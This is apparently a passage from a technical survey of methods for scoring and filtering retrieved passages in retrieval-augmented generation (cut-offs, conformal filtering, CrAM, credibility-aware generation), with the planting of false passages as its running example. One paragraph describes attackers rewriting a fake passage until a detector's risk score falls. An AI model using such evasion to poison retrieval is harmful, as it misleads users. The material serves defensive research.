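Yeh and Li didn't test passages that state a false answer. If the reader can't give the date without a passage, though, B looks just like a helpful document. A program that flagged passages that cause large shifts inside the reader would probably flag the one about the cattle fair and accept both passages that give an opening date.

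## Choosing which passages to keep: cut-offs and statistical guarantees

The simplest way to use a score is to drop every passage on the wrong side of a cut-off. A strict cut-off removes passages the reader needs, while a loose one lets passage B through. Developers often tune the cut-off by trial and error, but there are more principled ways to set it.

### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Let s be the probability that a passage is false, C_true the cost of losing a true passage and C_false the cost of keeping a false one. Dropping a passage is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of dropping it is (1 − s) × C_true. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of keeping it is s × C_false. Dropping is cheaper when

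s > C_true / (C_true + C_false)

If keeping a false passage is as bad as dropping a true one, the cut-off is 0.5. If it is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the program should drop some passages that are probably true. For a passage with s = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.9 if the program keeps it and 0.7 if the program drops it, in units of C_true.

The harm from keeping a false passage depends on what the system is for. A tool that suggests leads for a journalist to check can tolerate more false passages than one that gives drug doses. The harm also varies between passages in a single search. At a cut-off of 0.25, the program would drop both B and D from the bridge example, although D's error is harmless.

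### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if s is calibrated. Suppose a detector halves every probability, so that passages with a real risk of 0.4 score 0.2 and stay below the cut-off of 0.25. Keeping 100 of these passages gives a loss of 40 × 3 = 120, while dropping them would have given a loss of 60. In effect, the cut-off on the real risk has moved from 0.25 to 0.5. The detector's AUROC would not show this error, because halving every probability leaves the ranking of passages unchanged.

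A change in the share of false passages has a similar effect. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a collection where 25% of the passages are false, then used on one where 1% are. If true and false passages otherwise look the same as before, a passage that scores 0.9 now has only a 21% chance of being false, and the program should keep it.

Fixed cut-offs work especially badly with rerankers. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) explains that common ranking losses don't change when every score for a question shifts by the same amount. A reranker can therefore order the passages correctly for two questions while scoring one question's passages around 2 and the other's around 7.

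Temperature scaling uses labelled examples to bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. It divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities. In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.013 on one set of relevance decisions. Accuracy stayed at 57.1% because rescaling changes the model's confidence but not its decisions.

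### Passages that repeat or correct one another

The cost rule also treats each passage separately. If the search returns three copies of passage A, dropping two of them does no harm, but dropping all three may remove the answer. Now suppose a sixth passage corrects an error: "Older guidebooks give 1913, but the bridge opened in 1931." This passage is most useful when B is also in the prompt, because it resolves the conflict, yet a detector might mark it as suspect for containing the false year.

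Some methods score a whole set of passages instead. *AdaGReS* (2025) adds up the passages' similarity to the question and subtracts a penalty for their similarity to each other. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) trains a model on known evidence sets and altered versions of them, so that it gives each set a single score.

Neither method estimates whether a passage is true, and penalizing overlap can work against methods that do. A and B have nearly the same vector, so AdaGReS would tend to keep only one of them, regardless of which is true. If three independent archives all gave 1931, AdaGReS would tend to discard the agreement that RA-RAG uses as evidence.

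### Cut-offs that adapt to each question

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, found that the best cut-off varied widely from one question to the next. Their method sets a new one each time:

1. The search returns up to 20 documents, and a language model answers the question from each one separately.
2. A judge model receives the question, one document and the answer drawn from it, and says whether the document gives relevant information. The document's score is log P(yes) − log P(no), so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "yes" give a score of 2.20.
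3. The program averages the scores for that question and drops every document below the average.
4. A language model answers from the remaining documents, with the highest-scoring one first.

Chang and colleagues call the three models agents, but in their tests all three were the same model with different prompts. The table shows accuracy on two sets of trivia questions and a set of multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge).

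| Model and method | TriviaQA | PopQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no documents | 54.8 | 26.2 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary RAG | 69.4 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MAIN-RAG | 71.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MAIN-RAG with the order reversed | 70.2 | 53.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 68.4 | 29.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary RAG | 73.1 | 61.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MAIN-RAG | 74.1 | 64.0 | 61.9 |
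| Llama 3 8B, MAIN-RAG with the order reversed | 73.6 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

MAIN-RAG beat ordinary RAG by 1.0 to 6.3 points, but the cut-off may not account for most of the gain. With Mistral on PopQA, reversing the order of the same documents lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, more than the 3.4 that MAIN-RAG had gained. Chang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which should let most of the dropped documents back in. This changed accuracy by less than a point on TriviaQA and PopQA. It made a large difference only on ARC-Challenge with Llama, where accuracy fell from 61.9 to as low as 57.2.

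The advantage of using the average score as the cut-off is that the scores don't need to be calibrated. If every score for a question shifts by the same amount, so does the average, and the program keeps the same documents. But the cut-off is relative, so documents can pass even with very low scores. For a question about the capital of Gmina Czorsztyn, a Polish district, the judge gave the documents an average score of −8.4, or odds of about 4,600 to 1 against relevance, and the program still kept those above the average. This happened to work because one of the documents it kept mentioned the capital, Maniowy, in passing.

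The same rule would work badly for a credibility score, because it would keep about half of 20 passages whether all of them were true or all were false. MAIN-RAG in its present form wouldn't catch passage B either, because the judge would receive B together with the answer 1913, and the two are consistent.

With calibrated probabilities, a program can choose the number of passages for each question without averaging. Suppose four passages have relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1 expected relevant passages. The F1 score from keeping the top k is roughly

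2 × (sum of the top k probabilities) / (k + 2.1)

This gives 0.58 for one passage, 0.83 for two, 0.78 for three and 0.69 for four, so the program keeps two. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested this idea with Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text. The method reached an F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.630 for a cut-off tuned on labelled queries and 0.506 for always keeping ten documents.

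### Weighting searches by entropy

A program can also use the pattern of scores to decide which search to trust. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Retrieval for Long-Document RAG* (Jung and Wang, 2026) describes one such system, UMG-RAG. It cuts documents into chunks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 sentences and searches each size with two retrievers, one that matches meaning and one that matches words, producing ten lists of 100 candidates for each question.

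For each list, the program standardises the scores (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) and converts them into shares that add up to 1. It then measures how evenly the shares are spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p / log(number of candidates)

H is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one candidate has nearly all of the total. A list's confidence is 1 − H, and the program gives more weight to lists with higher confidence when it merges them. Finally, it divides each chunk's combined share by the square root of the chunk's length, which favours short chunks, and gives the reader the top five.

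For example, suppose each list has only four candidates. One retriever scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the top candidate a share of 0.77 and the list a confidence of 0.43. The other scores them 12, 10, 8 and 6, for a top share of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.27. The lists get weights of 0.61 and 0.39.

Standardising creates a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 would also give a confidence of 0.27, because standardising keeps only the relative spacing of the scores. The method therefore gives evenly spaced scores the same confidence whether they are nearly equal or far apart.

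This may help explain Jung and Wang's results. They tested three meaning-based retrievers with two readers on two question sets. Entropy weighting gave better answers than merging the lists by a fixed formula in six of the twelve combinations and worse answers in the other six. Its average F1 was 0.1 points lower, and it raised the search time from 1.6 to 5.2 seconds per question. A second version replaces the smallest chunks with the eight-sentence chunks around them, which added 2.6 points on average. They didn't try that step with the fixed formula, where it might have helped just as much.

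A retriever's confidence doesn't guarantee that its results are true. A retriever that scored a single false page far above the rest would get extra weight. Jung and Wang warn that the shares are not calibrated probabilities.

### Conformal filtering step by step

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of trusting the score's numerical value, it checks how the scorer rates passages that are known to be useful. To filter passages with a permitted miss rate of 10%:

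1. Collect 99 passages that people or a model have labelled as supporting the answer to a question.
2. Score them with the scorer that the live system will use.
3. Sort the scores and take the 10th lowest as the cut-off.
4. For each new question, keep every passage that scores at least that much.

This works because a new supporting passage, if it is the same kind of passage as the other 99, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The filter drops it only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10%.

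With n labelled passages and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × α rounded down. A 10% miss rate needs at least nine labelled passages. With fewer, k is zero and the filter has to keep everything.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that if you shuffled the new passage in with the labelled ones, every order would be equally likely. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, or even informative. Random scores would also keep 90% of the supporting passages, along with 90% of all the others. A better scorer lets the filter remove more of those other passages, but the guarantee stays the same.

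In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested conformal filtering on two document collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. They cut the documents into 500-character snippets and had Llama 3.3 70B label whether each one supported the query. One scorer measured the similarity between the snippet and query vectors, and the other was GPT-4o, prompted to rate relevance from 0 to 1. Both scorers met every target from 60% to 95% on both collections.

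On NeuCLIR, they also measured the quality of the answers with ARGUE F1, which uses lists of key facts drawn up by people.

| Share of supporting snippets to keep | Text removed, similarity score | F1 | Text removed, GPT-4o rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

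Chakraborty and colleagues report that filtering shortened the context by a factor of two to three. That is roughly right for filtering by GPT-4o's ratings, but on NeuCLIR, filtering by similarity score halved the text only at the 80% target. The gains in F1 were small, and they were largest with the lightest filtering.

Chakraborty and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed similarity cut-off of 0.50, which removed 35% of the text but kept only 76% of the supporting snippets. This is odd, because the conformal filter with the similarity score also uses a single cut-off for every question, and at the 90% target it removed the same amount of text. If both used the same vectors, they should have kept about the same snippets. The 76% is an average over questions, which may explain some of the difference.

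### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that a supporting passage has at least a 90% chance of being kept. This does not mean that a kept passage has a 90% chance of being supporting, though the two claims are easily confused. Suppose 20 of 100 passages support the answer, and the filter keeps 18 of them along with 40 others. It has kept 90% of the supporting passages, but only 31% of the passages it kept are supporting. Geissler and colleagues, who filter for passages from the right source document, make both claims, but their procedure justifies only the first.

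A filter can meet its target for keeping supporting passages and still keep many that don't support the claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses an NLI model to find passages that support or refute a given claim, with a separate conformal cut-off for each group. With a target of 90%, the filter kept at least one supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one. But on average, only 44.5% of the passages it kept as support actually supported the claim. With a weaker NLI model, the filter still came close to the target, at 87.7%, but kept 6.7 passages per claim instead of 3.3.

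Jenkins and Cardei guarantee only that their filter keeps at least one supporting passage. It kept every supporting passage for 45.7% of claims. A stricter version raised this to 91.6%, but the average number of passages kept rose from 3.3 to 8.3.

More importantly, none of these guarantees ensures that a passage is true. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, Llama's labels record whether a snippet supports an answer to the query, and passage B clearly supports one. The guarantee therefore applies to B as much as to A. Jenkins and Cardei state this limit in a remark titled "Inclusion is not truth".

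Their method does at least show where passages conflict. One of their examples is the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. One passage gave 40,625 and another gave 40,627, and the filter correctly classified the first as supporting the claim and the second as refuting it. Given the claim that the Vellmoor Bridge opened in 1931, it would probably list A as support and B as refutation, but a person or another program would still have to decide which to believe.

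The guarantee is also an average over questions. A filter can meet a 90% target by keeping every supporting passage for easy questions and only 80% for an equal number of hard ones.

### When new passages differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability often fails in ordinary use. Geissler and colleagues calibrated their filter on the correct passages among the top ten search results. If the search misses the right document, the filter may have no correct passage to keep. They tested 13 datasets with a permitted miss rate of 10%, so about 90% of questions should have had at least one passage left after filtering. The table shows six of these datasets, with GPT-3.5 judging whether Llama 3 8B's answers were correct.

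| Dataset | Questions with a passage left (%) | Correct without filter (%) | Correct with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97.9 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| ExpertQA | 93.7 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Natural Questions | 91.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| eManual | 82.7 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| FinQA | 75.8 | 59.7 | 49.5 |
| TAT-QA | 61.4 | 65.3 | 49.7 |

On TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, the filter kept either all ten passages or none, leaving the reader with no passages for 39% of the questions. Geissler and colleagues suggest that, before relying on a filter, users check what share of questions still have at least one passage, and the table supports this. Filtering raised accuracy on nine of the 13 datasets, but the losses were larger than the gains, so average accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

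Even some of the gains are doubtful. On CUAD, a set of questions about contracts, the filter also kept either all or none of the passages for each question, and it kept all of them for about 95% of questions. It could therefore have changed the prompt for only about 5% of questions, yet accuracy rose by 5.5 points. Some other difference between the two runs probably contributed.

A filter can miss its target even when it is calibrated on the same dataset. Jenkins and Cardei took separate calibration and test claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia. With a target of 90%, their filter kept a supporting passage for only 83.3% of the claims that had one. This rose to 88.6% when they shuffled the claims before dividing them, which suggests that the original split had put different kinds of pages in the two halves. For refuting passages, the filter reached only 67.3% against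 a target of 80%. A cut-off from FEVER also fell short on the dataset with the coronavirus example, where it kept a supporting passage for 77.9% of claims instead of 90%.

They also ran a small test with a live search, which found no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims. The guarantee doesn't apply to such claims, and the system didn't signal a problem. It could withhold a verdict, but it gave one for all 142 claims without evidence for or against them.

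Someone who plants false passages can break the assumption on purpose. Suppose a developer builds a conformal filter for falsehood by scoring the risk of 99 false passages and dropping any new passage that scores at least as high as the 10th lowest. This would catch 90% of new false passages, provided they resembled the 99. But an attacker can keep rewriting a passage until its risk score is low enough, much as Wan and colleagues used one model's criticism to make false evidence more convincing to other models. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out more generally that attackers design these documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that reads only the text relies on material the attacker controls.

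### Filtering claims in the finished answer

Conformal prediction can also filter the reader's answer instead of its passages. The program splits the answer into claims, scores each against the passages and deletes those below a cut-off. If the reader has written 1913, this filter can delete the claim but can't correct it to 1931. Dropping passage B beforehand might have prevented the error.

The guarantee also differs, in that it gives the probability that every claim left in an answer has support. To find the cut-off, the program records the highest score of any unsupported claim in each of a set of labelled answers. It then sets the cut-off high enough to remove all the unsupported claims from the chosen share of those answers. An answer with no claims left counts as a success, because it contains nothing unsupported.

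*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested this on systems that search up to three times per question. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, that share rose to 95.8% to 97.2%, but mostly because the filter emptied so many answers. A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), let the model decide whether to search again and included the newer GPT-6 Luna. The table shows results at the 95% target.

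| Model and measure | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answers not emptied (%) | 10.8 | 9.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fully supported among those (%) | 78.5 | 71.7 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers not emptied (%) | 22.0 | 31.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fully supported among those (%) | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, answers not emptied (%) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 51.2 |
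| GPT-6 Luna, fully supported among those (%) | 95.2 | 89.1 | 95.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers that kept any claims from 64.6% to 9.7%. Among those answers, the share with full support rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%. Part of the problem is that Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time. At the 95% target, the cut-off then equals the highest score of any unsupported claim in all 30, so one badly scored claim can remove every claim from most answers.

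Under their score, a claim does well if it is similar to a passage that is similar to the search query. A claim that the bridge opened in 1913 would score very well if the search had returned B. The labelling model was also given the reference answer, so its labels could reveal this problem during calibration, but only if the calibration questions included passages like B.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the calibration data differ from the test data. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims written by the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more claims they replaced, the further the share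 fell below the target, even though the scorers could compare each claim with a reliable reference text. A scorer that had to rely on retrieved passages, some of them false, would face a harder task.

Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well brought the results back to the target, but the stricter cut-off left many more answers empty. This approach also worked only when the calibration set contained enough false claims. With 10% false claims in calibration and 25% in the test, the results stayed far below the target, so a developer would need to know in advance roughly how common false claims will be.

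## Using the score: dropping, labelling or down-weighting a passage

Suppose a judge has rated passage A at 9 out of 10 for credibility and passage B, with its false date of 1913, at 2. A program can act on these ratings in at least four ways:

- It can drop B, so that the reader never sees it.
- It can write both ratings into the prompt and ask the reader to take them into account.
- It can do the same with a reader that someone has fine-tuned (trained further on examples) to heed written ratings.
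- It can scale down the reader's attention to B while the reader writes its answer.

Dropping and labelling change only the prompt, so they work with any reader, including closed models such as GPT-5. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning, and it must be repeated for each new reader. Scaling attention changes the calculations inside the model, so only someone running an open model can do it.

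The main argument against dropping a passage is that judges make mistakes. If the judge had rated A low, dropping it would remove the right answer, whereas the other three methods would leave it in the prompt. In *CrAM* (credibility-aware attention modification), Deng, Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for scaling attention instead. They also thought researchers had made more progress on producing credibility scores than on using them.

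### How CrAM scales attention

Attention is the calculation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its input. For each token, the model gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to 1, and takes more information from those with higher weights. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, and most have little to do with whether the model repeats a false passage.

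CrAM finds the heads that matter once, in advance:

1. Take a question with several true passages and one false one, and measure the probability that the reader gives to the false passage's answer.
2. Block a single head's attention to the false passage and measure the probability again. If it falls from 0.70 to 0.66, that head's contribution is 0.04.
3. Repeat this for every head, average the contributions over 100 questions and rank the heads.
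4. Use another 100 questions to choose how many of the top heads to modify.

When a user asks a question, CrAM converts the credibility scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In each chosen head, it multiplies the attention weight on each token by the normalised score of that token's passage. Tokens in the question and instructions get a score of 1. It then divides all the weights by their new total so they add up to 1 again.

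For example, suppose the search returns passages A, B and C, and one of the chosen heads initially pays most attention to B:

| | Credibility | Normalised | Attention before | After multiplying | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (opened 1931) | 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| B (opened 1913) | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| C (span finished 1930) | 7 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Question and instructions | | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

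This head now ignores B, and A's share has nearly doubled. The heads that CrAM didn't choose still read B as before.

The normalisation always gives the lowest-rated passage a 0, however credible it is. If three true passages had ratings of 9, 9 and 8, the chosen heads would give the third no attention. If all three had the same rating, the formula would divide zero by zero. Deng and colleagues always included at least one false passage when they tested CrAM, so their results don't show how much this harms performance when every passage is true.

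### Four genuine passages and one fake

Deng and colleagues compared CrAM with dropping and labelling on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, they retrieved four passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5 write a fake news report supporting a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 also used its own knowledge to rate the credibility of all five passages. The table shows exact-match scores for three small open models using those ratings.

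| Reader and questions | No passages | Four genuine | Fake added | Fake added, labelling | Fake added, dropping | Fake added, CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 7.2 | 27.6 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 28.0 | 55.3 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | 20.3 | 28.9 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 50.4 | 62.5 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
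| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 20.6 | 33.1 | 16.0 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 55.7 | 64.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

A single fake passage cut Llama3-8B's TriviaQA score from 64.3 to 36.8, far below the 55.7 the model scored from memory. Dropping low-rated passages raised the score to 57.7, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, and CrAM raised it to 62.2. Across the six rows, dropping achieved between 72% and 94% of CrAM's improvement over doing nothing.

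CrAM looks better when the baseline is the model answering from memory. Compared with that baseline, retrieving four genuine passages raised Llama3-8B's TriviaQA score by 8.6 points. Dropping passages preserved only 2.0 points of that gain, while CrAM preserved 6.5. Labelling passages left the model with a lower score than it got without retrieval.

Labelling was the weakest method in every row. It lowered Llama2-13B's TriviaQA score to 20.5, from 28.0 with no defence. The judge's mistakes can't fully explain the drop, because the model scored only 23.1 even with perfect labels. Llama3-8B did benefit from labels, so reader models differ in how they respond to them. The next section covers why they often ignore labels.

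### Better scores or a better method?

Deng and colleagues also tried perfect scores, giving every Wikipedia passage a 10 and every fake one a 1. They didn't report a result for dropping with these scores, but dropping the fake passages would leave exactly the four genuine ones, so the result is the same as in the "Four genuine" column. For Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, that is 64.3, compared with 64.4 for CrAM.

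The quality of the scores can matter much more than how a program uses them. With Llama2-13B on Natural Questions, CrAM reached 33.6 with perfect scores and 25.1 with GPT-3.5's, a difference of 8.5 points. With GPT-3.5's scores, switching from dropping passages to CrAM gained only 1.4 points.

GPT-3.5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for telling the genuine passages from the fake ones. A judge may do worse in ordinary use, because here, as in the ReliableRAG tests, the judge was rating its own writing. Also, all the fakes were in the style of CNN reports, while the genuine passages came from an encyclopedia.

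### Fake passages that reveal the answer

With perfect credibility scores, CrAM sometimes did better with the fake passage than ordinary RAG did without it, even though a false passage shouldn't help. On Natural Questions, Llama3-8B scored 36.9 using CrAM with the fake passage included, compared with 33.1 using ordinary RAG with only the four genuine passages.

Deng and colleagues suspected that the fake passages revealed the right answers. Their prompt had told GPT-3.5 to support the wrong answer "rather than" the right one, and it often denied the right answer by name. In one example, it wrote that the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was Einstein and not Röntgen. A reader that knows to distrust this sentence can infer that the answer is Röntgen. Passage B offers no such clue because it gives the wrong year without mentioning the right one.

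To check, they replaced every right answer in the fakes with "xxx" and ran the test again. All the scores below use perfect ratings.

| Reader and questions | Fake dropped | CrAM, original fakes | CrAM, right answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 52.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | 28.9 | 33.6 | 29.9 |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 |
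| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 36.9 | 33.8 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |

Masking lowered CrAM's score in every row, by 2.3 points on average. Without the clue, CrAM did worse than dropping in four of the six rows and was at most one point better in the other two. So if you know which passage is false, you may as well delete it.

CrAM's advantage over dropping should come from cases where the scores are unreliable, but the evidence for those cases is incomplete. With GPT-3.5's ratings, CrAM led dropping by an average of 2.7 points, though Deng and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison with the right answers masked. With perfect ratings, the clue from those answers was worth almost that much to CrAM, so it could account for much of the lead. The clue doesn't help dropping when the passage containing it is removed.

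The clue can reach the reader because the heads that CrAM doesn't modify still attend to the fake passage. Modifying every head should prevent this. With perfect ratings, it would be nearly the same as deleting the passage, except for a gap in the token numbering. For Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-13B, modifying every head gave scores within five points of those for the genuine passages alone. But Llama3-8B scored only 51.5 on TriviaQA, almost 13 points below its score with the genuine passages alone. Deng and colleagues treat this drop as evidence that CrAM has to choose its heads carefully. It's hard to see why hiding a passage from every head should do so much more harm than deleting it, though, and a technical side effect of the change seems at least as likely.

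### Training the reader to heed labels

If untrained readers make poor use of labels, they can be trained to use them. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call their method credibility-aware generation (CAG). They took about 15,000 examples from existing question-answering and dialogue datasets and labelled documents and single sentences as high, medium or low credibility. They used three levels instead of numbers to make the labels easier to learn and less sensitive to errors.

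GPT-3.5 then received each question with the labelled text and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that went through the evidence by credibility level before giving the answer. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations.

During training, the "credibility" labels came from a search model's relevance scores and did not measure truth. The researchers hoped that a reader trained to favour text marked "high" would do so whatever the label was based on. Their tests used a broader definition of credibility. A document starts with a relevance level from 1 to 3 and loses one level for each set period of age, down to a minimum of 1. Its final level is the lower of this result and the reliability of its source. If passage B came from an anonymous forum with a reliability of 1, its label would be "low" despite its perfect relevance.

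One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with fake articles written by the language models GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Every fake was labelled low and every genuine article high. The table shows exact match when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Reader | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 |
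| Llama 2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| CAG, Llama 2 7B | | 44.2 |
| CAG, Llama 2 13B | | 48.3 |
| CAG, Mistral 7B | | 61.3 |

Without labels, most of the untrained readers scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Labels helped some of them a lot but lowered Llama 2 70B's score by 15 points. All three CAG models did better than any untrained reader.

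The ordinary fine-tuning row shows a control model, which Pan and colleagues trained on the same data without credibility labels or explanations, apparently starting from Llama 2 7B. It scored 38.3 when given labels, so roughly three-quarters of the rise from 21.3 to 44.2 came from fine-tuning that had nothing to do with credibility. CAG also writes out its reasoning before answering, which might help by itself. The gap between CAG and the control was larger on questions that needed several documents. On HotpotQA, for example, CAG based on Llama 2 7B scored 50.9 and the control scored 37.2.

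Pan and colleagues report no result for dropping in the news test. Deleting the articles marked "low" would have left only genuine news, and a reader that still sees the fakes might not do better. They did compare CAG with dropping on general-knowledge questions, where the labels measured relevance, and CAG did clearly better. But they gave the shortened list of documents to untrained readers, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of keeping documents from the benefit of training.

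Better labels made a large difference here too. When Pan and colleagues replaced the search model's labels with ones that marked only the known supporting evidence as "high", the 7B model's average score on three datasets rose from 46.6 to 61.0. This gain was larger than the four-point lead the 13B model had with the search model's labels. With the new labels, the 13B model also scored 61.0.

CAG did badly in other researchers' tests. Deng and colleagues found that CrAM beat it with one, two or three fake passages, using perfect scores and the same base model. Jiang and colleagues, who developed ReliableRAG, measured an exact match of only 5.8 for the 7B version on HotpotQA. Both groups noticed that CAG writes long answers, which exact match penalises. When Deng and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the right one, CrAM still beat CAG in most cases.

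### Later comparisons

Jiang and colleagues compared labelling, dropping and CrAM on questions that need several documents, using GLM-4-Flash as the judge. Their results reverse the order that Deng and colleagues found. With Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, labelling scored 38.5 and CrAM scored 33.4. Across the nine combinations of three readers and three datasets, labelling beat CrAM in seven, tied in one and lost in one.

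CrAM's normalisation could be part of the reason, because it completely removes the document the judge rates lowest from the chosen heads' attention. If a question needs two documents and one of them is rated lowest, those heads are missing information needed for the answer, whereas labels leave both documents fully readable.

The same experiment provides little evidence about dropping itself, even though dropping appeared to work as well as labelling. The dropping method also kept the labels on the documents that remained, and in six of the nine combinations its scores matched those for labelling to two decimal places on both measures. The simplest explanation is that the cut-off hardly ever removed anything.

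The false documents also had the same flaw as those in the CrAM tests. In one, the writer denies that a university's mascot was based on Donald Duck, the right answer, and names Mickey Mouse instead. This may help explain why Llama3-8B scored 30.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA when the prompt included a false document and perfect labels, but only 23.5 with clean documents and no labels. The two prompts were also worded differently, which could have contributed.

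Li and Chen (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They start with user feedback that marks some documents as reliable or unreliable, and spread it to the rest through links between documents. Documents that support each other or share a source should have similar trust scores, and the scores of two that contradict each other should add up to about 1. If passages A and B contradict each other and users confirm A, B's score falls towards 0 without anyone having checked B.

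The program uses the scores twice. It ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × relevance and gives the reader the top five, and it writes each document's trust score into the prompt. Li and Chen tested these steps separately on 300 questions, half of which had planted false documents, with the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader:

| Use of the trust scores | Answers containing the right answer (%) | Genuine documents in the top five (%) |
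|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 54 |
| Labels only | 35 | 54 |
| Reranking only | 41 | 87 |
| Reranking and labels | 46 | 88 |
| Labels only, before feedback is spread | 27 | 54 |

Reranking works like dropping, except that it replaces the documents it removes with others. It gained 13 points, and labels alone gained 7. Using both gained 18, so the two methods complement each other. The last row is a control, and it shows that adding numbers to the prompt didn't help unless the numbers were informative.

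However, the trust scores were unusually good. Li and Chen simulated accurate feedback on 30% of the documents. On this dataset they also invented the sources and gave each one only true or only false documents, so a link between two documents from the same source always joined two true documents or two false ones. In a related test with GPT-4o-mini, removing these links lowered the full system's score from 49% to 44%, still well above the 31% for ordinary RAG.

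Reranking can also use fixed ratings for types of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a rating, such as 0.90 for a government site or 0.40 for content posted by users. A government page with a similarity of 0.6 then scores 0.54 and ranks above a forum page with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.36. The program retrieves three times as many documents as the reader will see, because otherwise reranking could only reorder the same documents. The ratings are assumptions about health information and don't come from data.

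*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes two other ways to use reliability when choosing documents. One selects a set of documents that don't contradict each other, favouring the more reliable ones. The other, for large collections, draws weighted samples of documents and combines the results.

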